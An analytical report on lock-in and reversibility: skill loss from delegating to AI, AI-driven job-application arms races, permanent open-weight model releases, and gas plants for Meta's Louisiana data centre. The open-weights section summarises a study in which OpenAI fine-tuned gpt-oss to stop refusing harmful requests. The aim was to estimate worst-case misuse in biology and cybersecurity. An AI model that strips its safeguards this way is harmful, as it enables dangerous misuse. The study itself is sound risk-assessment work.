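The threshold depends heavily on people's initial skill and how much they already delegate. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their work, so AI with a *K* of 0.85 is better than most of them from the start. If they instead begin with a skill of 0.95 and delegate almost nothing, the equations predict that they will keep nearly all their skill for any *K* below 1. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

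The paper's claim about recovery is even weaker. It says that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 time steps. Solving the paper's equation with its own settings gives about 92 steps. The 2,000 figure appears to assume that people keep learning at their very slow initial speed, but in the model learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which matches the equation for people who start with 1% of full skill.

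Recovery takes only slightly longer than the original loss. With the baseline settings, people who delegate everything fall from 99% of full skill to 1% in about 153 steps, and climb back in about 168 once they stop delegating. If a step is a week, recovery takes a little over three years.

In the model, dependence becomes permanent because people with little skill never choose to stop delegating. AI outperforms them and everyone else is using it, so they would practise only if someone ordered them to. Lambiotte's model contains a similar trap. In both models, the speed of recovery depends on an untested assumption about relearning.

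The forgetting rates are also based on little data. Park and colleagues estimated each one from a single result, such as the fall in Polish doctors' detection of adenomas. They assumed that those doctors had used AI continuously for three months, but the doctors had worked without it in almost half of their examinations.

The most useful part of the model may be ε, which stands for whatever helps people learn when they have little skill, such as teachers, manuals and apprenticeships. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 78 steps to 28. An employer that keeps a few good teachers could therefore recover much faster than one that keeps none, even if most of its staff have lost the skill.

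### If AI replaces or teaches the skill

The loss of senior programmers in the example might never cause a problem. If AI makes each senior 13% more productive by 2037, the remaining 887 will do as much work as 1,000 did before. For decades, compilers have reliably produced the machine code that computers run, so many programmers cannot write it themselves, and few employers regard this as a problem.

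AI might also shorten training. If juniors needed three years instead of six, extra recruits hired in 2034 would be ready in 2037, not 2040. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, faster learning is the only effect of AI that permanently reduces the number of juniors per senior, because a firm then needs fewer juniors to produce the same number of experts. Hiring fewer juniors would not be a mistake in that case. The trials suggest that faster learning depends on juniors using AI to understand the work, not just to finish it.

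Both possibilities make a shortage less likely only while AI is available. If the industry had to stop using AI, the 887 seniors would lose their 13% gain in output and still have to do the work of 1,000.

### Code that is cheap to replace

Two large rewrites in 2026 show how much AI has already changed programming. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude rewrote the original 535,000 or so lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer who led that project put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year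 or two.

Rewrites like these make some decisions much easier to reverse. A company that chose the wrong programming language used to be stuck with it because replacing the code cost too much. Now it may be able to switch for less than one senior engineer costs per year. It can also go back to the old version at first, but this becomes harder as programmers add features only to the new one.

People cannot learn code as fast as AI can write it. Assuming a reading speed of 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 27 working weeks to read as much code as the original Bun contained, and 40 to read Copilot's new software. Engineers who worked on the old version still know what the program should do, and automated tests can catch many mistakes, but those engineers may not know where to look when the new code fails in a way the tests don't cover.

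As long as AI is available, it can help find faults in a program or rewrite the faulty parts. If the company loses access, it will need people who can maintain the code themselves, and juniors used to learn to do this by fixing small faults. A company could preserve some of that knowledge by having a junior and a senior regularly repair real faults without AI, which would slow repairs but also train a future senior.

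## Job applications: leaving a practice that others keep

An employer that starts hiring juniors again may receive hundreds of applications for each job, many of them written with AI, and may use AI to reject most of them. An applicant could go back to writing her own letters tomorrow, and an employer could go back to reading applications itself, but neither would restore the old hiring process because everyone else would still be using AI. This is a network effect, in which a practice becomes more valuable to each user, or harder to leave, as more people adopt it.

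### More applications and more filters

Three in four US job seekers use AI to polish their applications, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2025 LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, up more than 45% in a year. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) describes a recruiter who took down a job ad after it drew more than 1,200 applications in a few days. Three months later she was still choosing between candidates. Some applicants pay for AI agents that find jobs and apply on their behalf.

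UK employers received an average of 141 applications per graduate job in 2026, up from 86 in 2023, according to *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026). AI explains only part of the long-term rise. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), which collects these figures, recorded 38 applications per job in 2002/3, so the number had more than doubled before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Each student also applies for more graduate jobs when they are scarce.

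Employers have responded with AI of their own. Only one application in 20 leads to an interview, and AI filters reject the vast majority, according to *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that some employers also use AI to conduct interviews. Applicants, in turn, are rewriting their CVs to get past the software, according to *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026). Daniel Chait, chief executive of the hiring-software company Greenhouse, calls this an "AI doom loop."

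Neither side has clearly gained. *'It feels challenging to break through'* (Munis, 2026) reports that two-thirds of recruiters say qualified people have become harder to find. The AI company Glean gets thousands of applications a day, but its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that other employers hire the best candidates before he can look at a fifth of them.

An employer or applicant who stopped using AI while others kept using it would be worse off. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports that the average job on Greenhouse's platform attracts about 254 applicants. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each, one vacancy would take 21 hours. An employer that turned off its AI filter would have to do this work and would receive just as many applications. An applicant who gave up AI would send out fewer applications and face just as many competitors for each job.

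### What a good letter used to show

An employer can learn something from a cover letter even if its contents are unremarkable, because writing it takes effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied what happened to this information on Freelancer.com, a website where employers advertise small jobs and freelancers reply with a short letter and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

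Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the letters from 0 to 18, giving the most weight to signs that the freelancer had read the advertisement and understood the task. In the table, the figures after ChatGPT's release come from late March to July 2024, except the number of applications, which covers the whole period.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
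| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped as much as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Did better letters predict a five-star result? | Yes | No |

A "better letter" here is one that scores a standard deviation higher, a typical difference between letters. The third row shows that a better letter became about two-fifths less valuable to the freelancer. The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release and continued after Freelancer.com introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, which suggests that AI caused it.

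Employers could still tell the letters apart, since the scores varied more than before. But a good letter no longer showed that the freelancer had made an effort. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a letter wrote better ones, and those who made more effort were more likely to do the job well. Among letters written with the website's AI tool, those that took longer to write scored lower.

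Freelancers who still wrote their own letters lost out too. Their letters counted for less because employers could not tell who had used AI.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed cover letters from it. In the model, employers then hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to charge more, so they lost work when employers had to choose mostly on price. The real effect by 2024 was probably smaller, since letters still had some value. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, AI also had a modest effect, reducing evaluators' ability to pick out skilled candidates by 4–9%.

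In the simulation, freelancers were worse off but employers gained slightly, because lower wages made up for worse hires. If that is right, employers on such a website have little reason to pay for a return to informative letters, even if one were possible.

### The point where leaving stops paying

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how a group can get stuck with one of two practices. In his model, people arrive one at a time and permanently choose a practice. Half naturally prefer one and half the other, but everyone also gains from choosing what earlier arrivals chose.

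Suppose applicants choose between writing with AI and writing without it. Each applicant gets 7 points for choosing the practice she prefers or 2 for choosing the other, plus 2 points for every earlier applicant who made the same choice. The extra points might arise because employers adapt their forms and filters to the kind of application they receive most. The table shows the choice for an applicant who prefers to write without AI.

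| Earlier AI users | Earlier handwriters | Points for using AI | Points for writing by hand | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | By hand |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 9 | By hand |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 9 | AI |
| 8 | 1 | 18 | 9 | AI |

She chooses AI once its users outnumber handwriters by three. Under the general rule in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, she switches when the lead exceeds the difference between her two basic payoffs divided by the gain per user, which here is (7 − 2) ÷ 2 = 2.5. After that, every newcomer chooses AI and the lead keeps growing. With these numbers, one practice wins after nine arrivals on average, and which one wins is a matter of chance.

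Small incentives cannot reverse the outcome. When AI leads by eight users to one, writing by hand is worth 9 points less, so a 5-point subsidy would persuade nobody. A large enough subsidy could swing the market, but it might drive out AI altogether. Arthur (1983) warned of this kind of risk in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Both practices can survive, however, if the gains from having more users level off. The model assumes that nobody owns either practice, but a company that owned a better one could pay people to switch.

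Suppose twelve applicants all use AI but have come to prefer writing by hand. Each gets 24 points. Anyone who gives up AI alone gets 7, but if all twelve gave it up together, each would get 29. They don't need unanimous agreement, because if six give it up together, each of the others does better by following (19 points) than by continuing to use AI (12).

A practice is individually reversible if one user can leave it and get back what she had before, and collectively reversible if the whole group can. Arthur's simplest example is drivers choosing which side of the road to use. No driver can safely change sides alone, but Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right one morning in 1967.

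### When the practice gets worse as it spreads

Applicants who agreed to give up AI would have a strong reason to break the agreement, unlike Swedish drivers, who had no reason to go back to the left after switching to the right. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with the highest-scoring letters were nearly four times as likely as average to get the job. Letters from Freelancer.com's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, close to the top range. If everyone else wrote without AI, a single applicant using it would have a large advantage.

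Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to this kind of problem. The value of delegating work to AI becomes

*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort required and *r* is the gain from each person doing the same. In Arthur's model, only the last term changes as a practice spreads. In Hila's, quality also falls once enough people delegate, because errors multiply while people lose the ability to spot them. In hiring, the letters lose their value as information instead.

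Suppose the twelve applicants face new payoffs. An application written with AI takes 1 unit of effort. Its quality is 10 when up to four applicants use AI, then falls by 1 with each further user, reaching 2 when all twelve use it. An application written by hand takes 4 units of effort and always has a quality of 12. The table shows one applicant's payoff when *r* is 0.5.

| The other eleven | She uses AI | She writes by hand |
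|---|---|---|
| All write by hand | 10.5 | 9 |
| All use AI | 8 | 3.5 |

She does better with AI in both cases, yet all twelve would be better off if they all wrote by hand (9 points each) than if they all used AI (8 each). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. AI became less valuable to its users as it spread, but none of them gains by giving it up alone.

Leaving together is no longer enough either, because anyone can then gain 1.5 points by going back to AI. A 2-point penalty for using AI would prevent that. But it would not lead anyone to stop while the other eleven carried on, since leaving alone means losing 4.5 points. The group needs both a coordinated exit and a rule that stays in force afterwards.

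Hila's argument is purely theoretical, and the outcome depends on the values assumed. If people gained nothing from doing what others do (*r* = 0), AI would be worth 2 points when all twelve used it and writing by hand would be worth 3, so someone would stop using AI even without an agreement to stop together. Hila also expects that some careful users may hold out and keep a group from delegating everything.

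### Ways to leave together

Hila suggests that small groups can agree on standards by talking, while larger groups need institutions with rules, audits and penalties. Job applicants are mostly strangers competing with one another, so they would need such institutions.

A ban on AI-written letters would be difficult to enforce. Honest applicants would benefit if they could prove that they wrote their own letters. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes field experiments in which recruiters put more value on good human-written letters after learning that applicants were using AI. But recruiters often guess wrong about who is human. In a survey reported in Cawley's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (2026), 90% of respondents admitted turning away real candidates they had taken for AI.

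Supervised tests and in-person interviews are more promising because they show what applicants can do without AI. An employer can introduce them without waiting for others, since the results are informative whatever other employers do. Supervision matters because, as ISE (2026) reports, misconduct involving AI is already disrupting graduate recruitment.

The difficulty is deciding whom to test. Giving 254 applicants an hour each would take more than six working weeks, so most employers would still need to filter them first, probably with AI. An employer could instead pick 20 applicants at random. If a tenth of all applicants were suitable, the 20 would include two suitable people on average, and at least one nearly 90% of the time. Employers in the same industry could also share a supervised test that each applicant takes once, but no single employer can make the others take part.

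Limits on applications would directly reduce their number. Horton and Vasserman, in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications* (2021), tested a mild version in an experiment on an online labour market. Jobs stopped accepting applications at a set number unless the employer clicked a button to allow more. These jobs received 11% fewer applications, and the limit had no detectable effect on whether the employer hired someone or how well the match worked out. But the experiment took place before ChatGPT, and now that AI agents can apply within minutes, a limit per job might favour whoever has the fastest agent.

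A limit per applicant avoids that problem, but it needs an institution that covers most of the market. UCAS, the shared admissions service for UK universities, generally allows each applicant five choices. The American Economic Association lets new economists signal special interest to no more than two employers, and the economists who designed the scheme found that a signal improved the chance of an interview. A job site that imposed a strict limit by itself would risk losing applicants to its competitors.

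Such limits restore only part of what employers have lost. An economist writing for Knowledge at Wharton points out that letters used to signal both a candidate's ability and her interest in the job, and that AI is weakening both signals. An applicant with only five choices shows which jobs she wants, but the employer still has to find out whether she can do the work.

Some people now skip applications and look for jobs through personal contacts. Sanjay Beri, chief executive of the software company Netskope, told Fortune that the only reliable way to get a job now is to get to know someone at the company instead of applying. This can work for the applicant and spare the employer a large number of applications. But the employer may never consider people without contacts, including some who might once have won an interview with a careful letter.

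## Publishing model weights: a release that cannot be recalled

Once a developer has published an AI model's weights, no agreement can bring the model back. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how a model turns a question into an answer. Producing them takes long and expensive training, but copying the finished file is easy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, alter it or pass it on.

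The best-known models are instead hosted: the developer keeps the weights private and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can correct, restrict or withdraw the model for everyone at once. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered only foreign nationals, but to comply the company had to disable the model abruptly for all its customers. It later restored access worldwide, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could still have switched off its own service, but everyone with a copy could have kept using the model.

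### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. They were its first open-weight models since GPT-2, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025).

OpenAI had postponed the release of its open-weight model twice. Chief executive Sam Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to "something unexpected and quite amazing," with no obvious connection to safety (Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). In July, a week before the new launch date, he said the company needed time for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, likewise said, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning retired (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight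 model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)).

The second delay lasted about three weeks. By Henry's reasoning about the forest road, the delay was worthwhile only if the extra tests could have changed the decision.

### Testing what others could make of the model

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this is the wrong test, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further) until it stops refusing. OpenAI would then have no effective way to intervene, so the researchers tried to find out in advance how dangerous an altered copy could be.

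They simulated an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a nearly finished copy of the larger model to comply with harmful requests and be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Then they compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and with open-weight models from three Chinese developers. They did not release the altered versions.

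The altered model almost stopped refusing requests, which confirms that we can learn little about an open-weight model from a refusal test. In biology the altered model improved substantially, but it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests and about the same as o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. In cybersecurity the extra training barely helped. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

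OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group considered whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. The group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High, and the company found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well.

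The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they acknowledge that an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of the model than they did. They were also limited to the methods of 2025, while people will still be able to apply the methods of 2030 to copies of the weights. A company can retest a hosted model every year and withdraw it if the results change.

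Because developers cannot recall released weights, they also need to take precautions earlier in development. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that filtering hazardous material out of the training data is one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes model weights. OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering does little. It cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but the model did roughly as well in biology as a similar model without that cut.

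### What a release adds

OpenAI's second question comes from the marginal-risk argument, which judges a release by what it adds to the dangers that already exist. If an attacker can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding this one protects nobody. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the argument into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

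1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the added risk.
5. Consider how hard the added risk would be to defend against.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

How much risk publishing weights adds depends on the harm. Kapoor and colleagues found little added risk from using open models to discover software flaws, partly because defenders can use AI too. They found considerable added risk from fake intimate images of real people, where good defences seemed hard to find. The finding on software flaws predates models good enough at hacking to alarm governments. A developer that relied on it to publish weights in 2024 could not recall them now, even if it changed its mind.

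The main objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose, on some scale of dangerous ability, that each of ten successive releases is 5% above the best open-weight model then available. Each adds little, but the tenth is 63% above the starting point. Since nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each release permanently raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

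The choice of baseline matters too. A published model that is no more capable than a hosted one can still add risk, because the host can monitor its customers and close their accounts. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

Kapoor and colleagues never meant their procedure to settle whether to publish a model. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits, or count what people lose if a developer keeps its model closed. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argue that because developers would be "powerless to backtrack" the harms, they should look for safer ways to get the same benefits, at least for highly capable models. The marginal-risk argument is most convincing when close equivalents are already public, and weakens the further a model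 goes beyond them.

### What developers and governments have decided

A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but cannot recall them once they are published. Some developers have therefore released models in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access to the hosted version, and published the full weights last. The weights were public by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

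Thinking Machines, a US company led by Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 but held back a smaller version's weights until it had finished testing (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives irreversibility as a reason for testing and staged releases. Meta went further, judging one of its models "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

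Staging a release lets a developer learn before it commits to publishing the weights, whereas the claims office could learn only by becoming more dependent. But customers of a hosted model use it with the safeguards in place, so their behaviour reveals little about what people will do once they can remove those safeguards. Staging therefore does not replace worst-case testing.

Governments have mostly left open release alone. A US export rule of January 2025, later rescinded in full, controlled the weights of some advanced models but exempted published ones. The agency responsible said the benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks," as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The word "currently" suggests that officials could revisit this judgment, but a new one would affect only new releases.

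Industry has lobbied against limits on open-weight models. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed a letter to US policymakers by early August. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among other benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

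China's position is less settled than its many open releases suggest. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called both for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance the two. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That exemption may be generous to developers, but it also reflects the fact that a licence cannot recall a file that people abroad have already downloaded.

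### Irreversible for the developer, freeing for the user

The same permanence protects users. The industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights give people more control over the technology they rely on. A decision that is irreversible for the party making it can therefore make other parties' decisions easier to reverse.

| What happens | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
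| The developer finds a serious flaw | It can fix or withdraw the model for everyone | It can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone use it |
| Someone misuses the model | The developer may notice and close the account | The developer usually cannot see the misuse or stop it |
| The developer retires the model or goes out of business | Users lose the model | Existing copies keep working |
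| The developer raises its price | Users pay more or switch to another model | Users can run the model themselves or pay another company to host it |

If the claims office had its own copy of the weights, no supplier could cut it off at thirty days' notice. A copy could also make output reversal easier. If the office had kept the exact version that refused the water-damage claims, it could rerun old claims through it to look for the pattern, even if the developer had since replaced that version. But the office would still be just as dependent on AI.

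People harmed by someone else's misuse of a copy had no say in the release and may gain nothing from the freedom it gives users. An assessment limited to whether "the decision" is reversible will miss this, because the answer differs for the developer, the office and the victim.

### What it takes to rely on a copy

Owning a copy of a model's weights is of little use without the hardware to run it. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights and the largest open-weight release up to that point. If each weight takes up half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes, and just loading it requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion weights, would fit on one such chip. An organisation that wants to run the biggest models will usually have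 to rent the computers, so it will still depend on a cloud company. But it can move the weights from one cloud to another, which it cannot do with a hosted model.

It also takes over the maintenance, which includes watching for newly discovered flaws and deciding whether to install a corrected version. Tse and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so an office that adapts a model to its own claims has to test it again afterwards.

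The copy also becomes outdated, because it keeps working as it did on the day of release while newer models improve and the world changes. The office can supply this year's policy documents with each request, but it can't get a better model unless somebody publishes one. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national AI projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral. It warns that many such projects will have to look elsewhere for their next model if Meta keeps its best work closed.

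Open-weight models from elsewhere are often Chinese. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically are exchanging one dependency for another. The new dependency is milder in one way, because a Chinese developer cannot take back the copies Europeans already have, but it could stop publishing new models. How much that matters to a user depends on how long the current model would remain good enough for their work.

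## Gas plants for Meta's Louisiana data centre: carbon lock-in and stranded assets

In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas power plants to supply an AI data centre for Meta, and it wants to build seven more. The plants should last 30 years, but the contract to buy electricity for the data centre runs for 15.

If Meta's demand ends early, the plants could become stranded assets, losing their value before the end of their expected life. Or they could keep burning gas for decades because they already exist and are cheap to run. Climate researchers call this carbon lock-in and have developed ways to estimate it before construction begins.

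### From three plants to ten

Meta announced the data centre, now called Hyperion, in December 2024 as a $10 billion project in rural north-eastern Louisiana. The state's utility regulators voted four to one to approve three gas plants for it, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). Each plant can produce 754 megawatts (MW), or 2,262 MW in total, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Entergy originally expected the three plants to cost $3.2 billion.

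Regulators fast-tracked the decision after Entergy argued that delays might lead Meta to build in another state, according to a Citigroup report cited in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center*. The settlement they approved, set out in Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), exempted Entergy from the usual competitive bidding. Work on two of the plants began that December, according to Mckendry's *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout* (2026).

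In March 2026 Entergy and Meta agreed on seven more plants. The ten plants together would increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%, according to *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026). *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks* (Arbaje, 2026) reports that the regulators plan to vote on the seven new plants on 16 December 2026. Arbaje works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that is challenging the plan.

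The expected cost has risen faster than the number of plants. *Data centers' AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans* (Singerman, 2026) puts the cost of the seven new plants at $12.9 billion, or about $2.4 million per MW, compared with $1.4 million per MW for the first three. The two estimates add up to $16.1 billion, although Blum reported a total of nearly $11 billion in March. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants under construction is already over its original budget.

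### Who pays if Meta leaves

Entergy's customer is Laidley, a company Meta created for the project. Laidley's contract lasts 15 years, with up to three extensions of five years each. Entergy set the minimum monthly charges to cover the annual cost of the plants and other new equipment during the contract, and Laidley owes a termination fee if it leaves early. These terms appear in Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), which environmental lawyers filed for two groups that oppose the project.

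The problem comes after the contract ends. If Entergy spreads the cost of the plants evenly over 30 years, half will still be unpaid after 15. That is $1.6 billion for the first three plants, or about $8 billion for all ten. Entergy argues that Meta's payments will exceed the annual cost of the new equipment, while critics warn that other customers could have to pay the remaining cost after 15 years. Both could be right, because the critics are describing the years after the contract ends.

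Under the settlement, the plants serve all of Entergy Louisiana's customers, and the company is entitled to a "reasonable opportunity" to recover what it prudently spends building them. If Laidley leaves, Entergy must try to get the most value from any spare capacity and ask the regulators how to use the termination fee. Other customers would probably pay much of the remaining cost through their bills.

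Regulators can make a utility absorb a loss if they find it acted imprudently. In 2017 a South Carolina utility abandoned a nuclear project after spending billions on it. The state's regulators found that the utility had deliberately withheld information, and they barred it from recovering $1.96 billion from customers, according to Earthjustice.

Soon after the Louisiana vote, Meta moved the data centre into a joint venture that borrowed $27 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl now own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns the rest. Meta rents the data centre on a series of four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033. If the owners then sold it for too little to repay the investors, Meta would make up the difference.

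Earthjustice argues that this undermines the protection for Entergy's other customers, because Meta can now leave after four years. This conflates Meta's lease with Laidley's electricity contract. Ending the lease would not end the electricity contract, but it could leave Laidley without the income to honour it. The other customers' protection would then depend heavily on Meta's capped guarantee of Laidley's debts to Entergy. Meta signed that guarantee as Laidley's parent company, which it no longer is. According to Earthjustice, Entergy said it had a legal opinion on the guarantee but never showed it to the other parties.

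If the plants started in 2029 and Meta left in 2033, about 87% of their cost would remain instead of half. For the first three plants, that means $2.8 billion instead of $1.6 billion, before subtracting the termination fee. This is a large increase, but not the "exponential" one Earthjustice predicts. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from February 25, 2026 Open Session* (2026) record that the regulators declined to act on the motion.

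Meta has therefore kept its own decision fairly reversible by paying others to make long commitments. It has promised to cover the investors' losses, but Entergy's other customers are protected only by a fee and a capped guarantee of uncertain force.

### Three kinds of lock-in

Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) introduced the idea of carbon lock-in to explain why industrial economies keep using fossil fuels when cleaner technologies exist. He argued that technologies and institutions reinforce each other. For example, regulators let an electricity company earn a return on the plants it builds, which encourages it to build more. Larger systems make electricity cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra demand justifies another plant. David's account of typists and keyboards describes a similar kind of reinforcement, but Unruh's gives governments a larger role.

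*Carbon Lock-In* (2016), by Karen Seto, Unruh and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of lock-in. Infrastructural lock-in comes from long-lived equipment; institutional lock-in from laws, contracts and organisations that benefit from the existing system; and behavioural lock-in from people's habits.

Besides the new plants, the infrastructure in Louisiana includes pipeline capacity for 250,000 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas a day, which Entergy has reserved from February 2028 to January 2048. If Meta's electricity contract also started in 2028, the pipeline contract would outlast it by about five years. The plants would join a system that already relied on gas for more than 75% of Louisiana's electricity as of 2024, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026).

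Even if demand for AI fell, investors and local politicians would have reasons to look for another use for the plants. Entergy has raised its four-year investment plan by nearly a third to $57 billion, mainly to build plants for Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (2026). Entergy's share price rose 7% on the day it announced the seven additional plants. The commissioner who proposed approving the first three said the data centre would bring jobs to one of the poorest parts of the state.

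Behavioural lock-in involves people far from Louisiana, who add a little to the demand for data centres when they stop writing or programming without AI and may never learn where the electricity comes from. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) likewise argue in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that AI can harm the environment by becoming entrenched in other systems, as well as through its own use of energy and water. Their report is a literature review with six interviews, and they say the size of these effects is hard to measure.

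### Committed emissions

In 2010, Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews estimated that the world's existing power plants, vehicles and other equipment would emit about 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over 50 years if used for their normal lifetimes. Such future emissions are called committed emissions. In 2014, Davis and Robert Socolow proposed counting a plant's lifetime emissions in the year it opens, when the usual annual accounts show almost none of them.

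A power plant's committed emissions are its capacity multiplied by its average load, its emissions per unit of electricity and its remaining life. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know* puts the original data centre's demand at roughly 2,600 MW. That is more than the first three plants can produce, so they might run almost constantly. The table assumes an average load of 85%, to allow for maintenance. Singerman puts the full campus's demand at 5,000 MW, or 66% of the capacity of all ten plants.

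Burning a million Btu of gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide. A new plant of this type burns about 6.5 million Btu to produce a megawatt-hour of electricity, so it emits roughly 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

| | Three approved plants | All ten plants |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2,262 MW | 7,540 MW |
| Average load | 85% | 66% |
| Emissions per year | 5.9 million tonnes | 15.3 million tonnes |
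| Emissions over 15 years | 88 million tonnes | 230 million tonnes |
| Emissions over 30 years | 177 million tonnes | 460 million tonnes |

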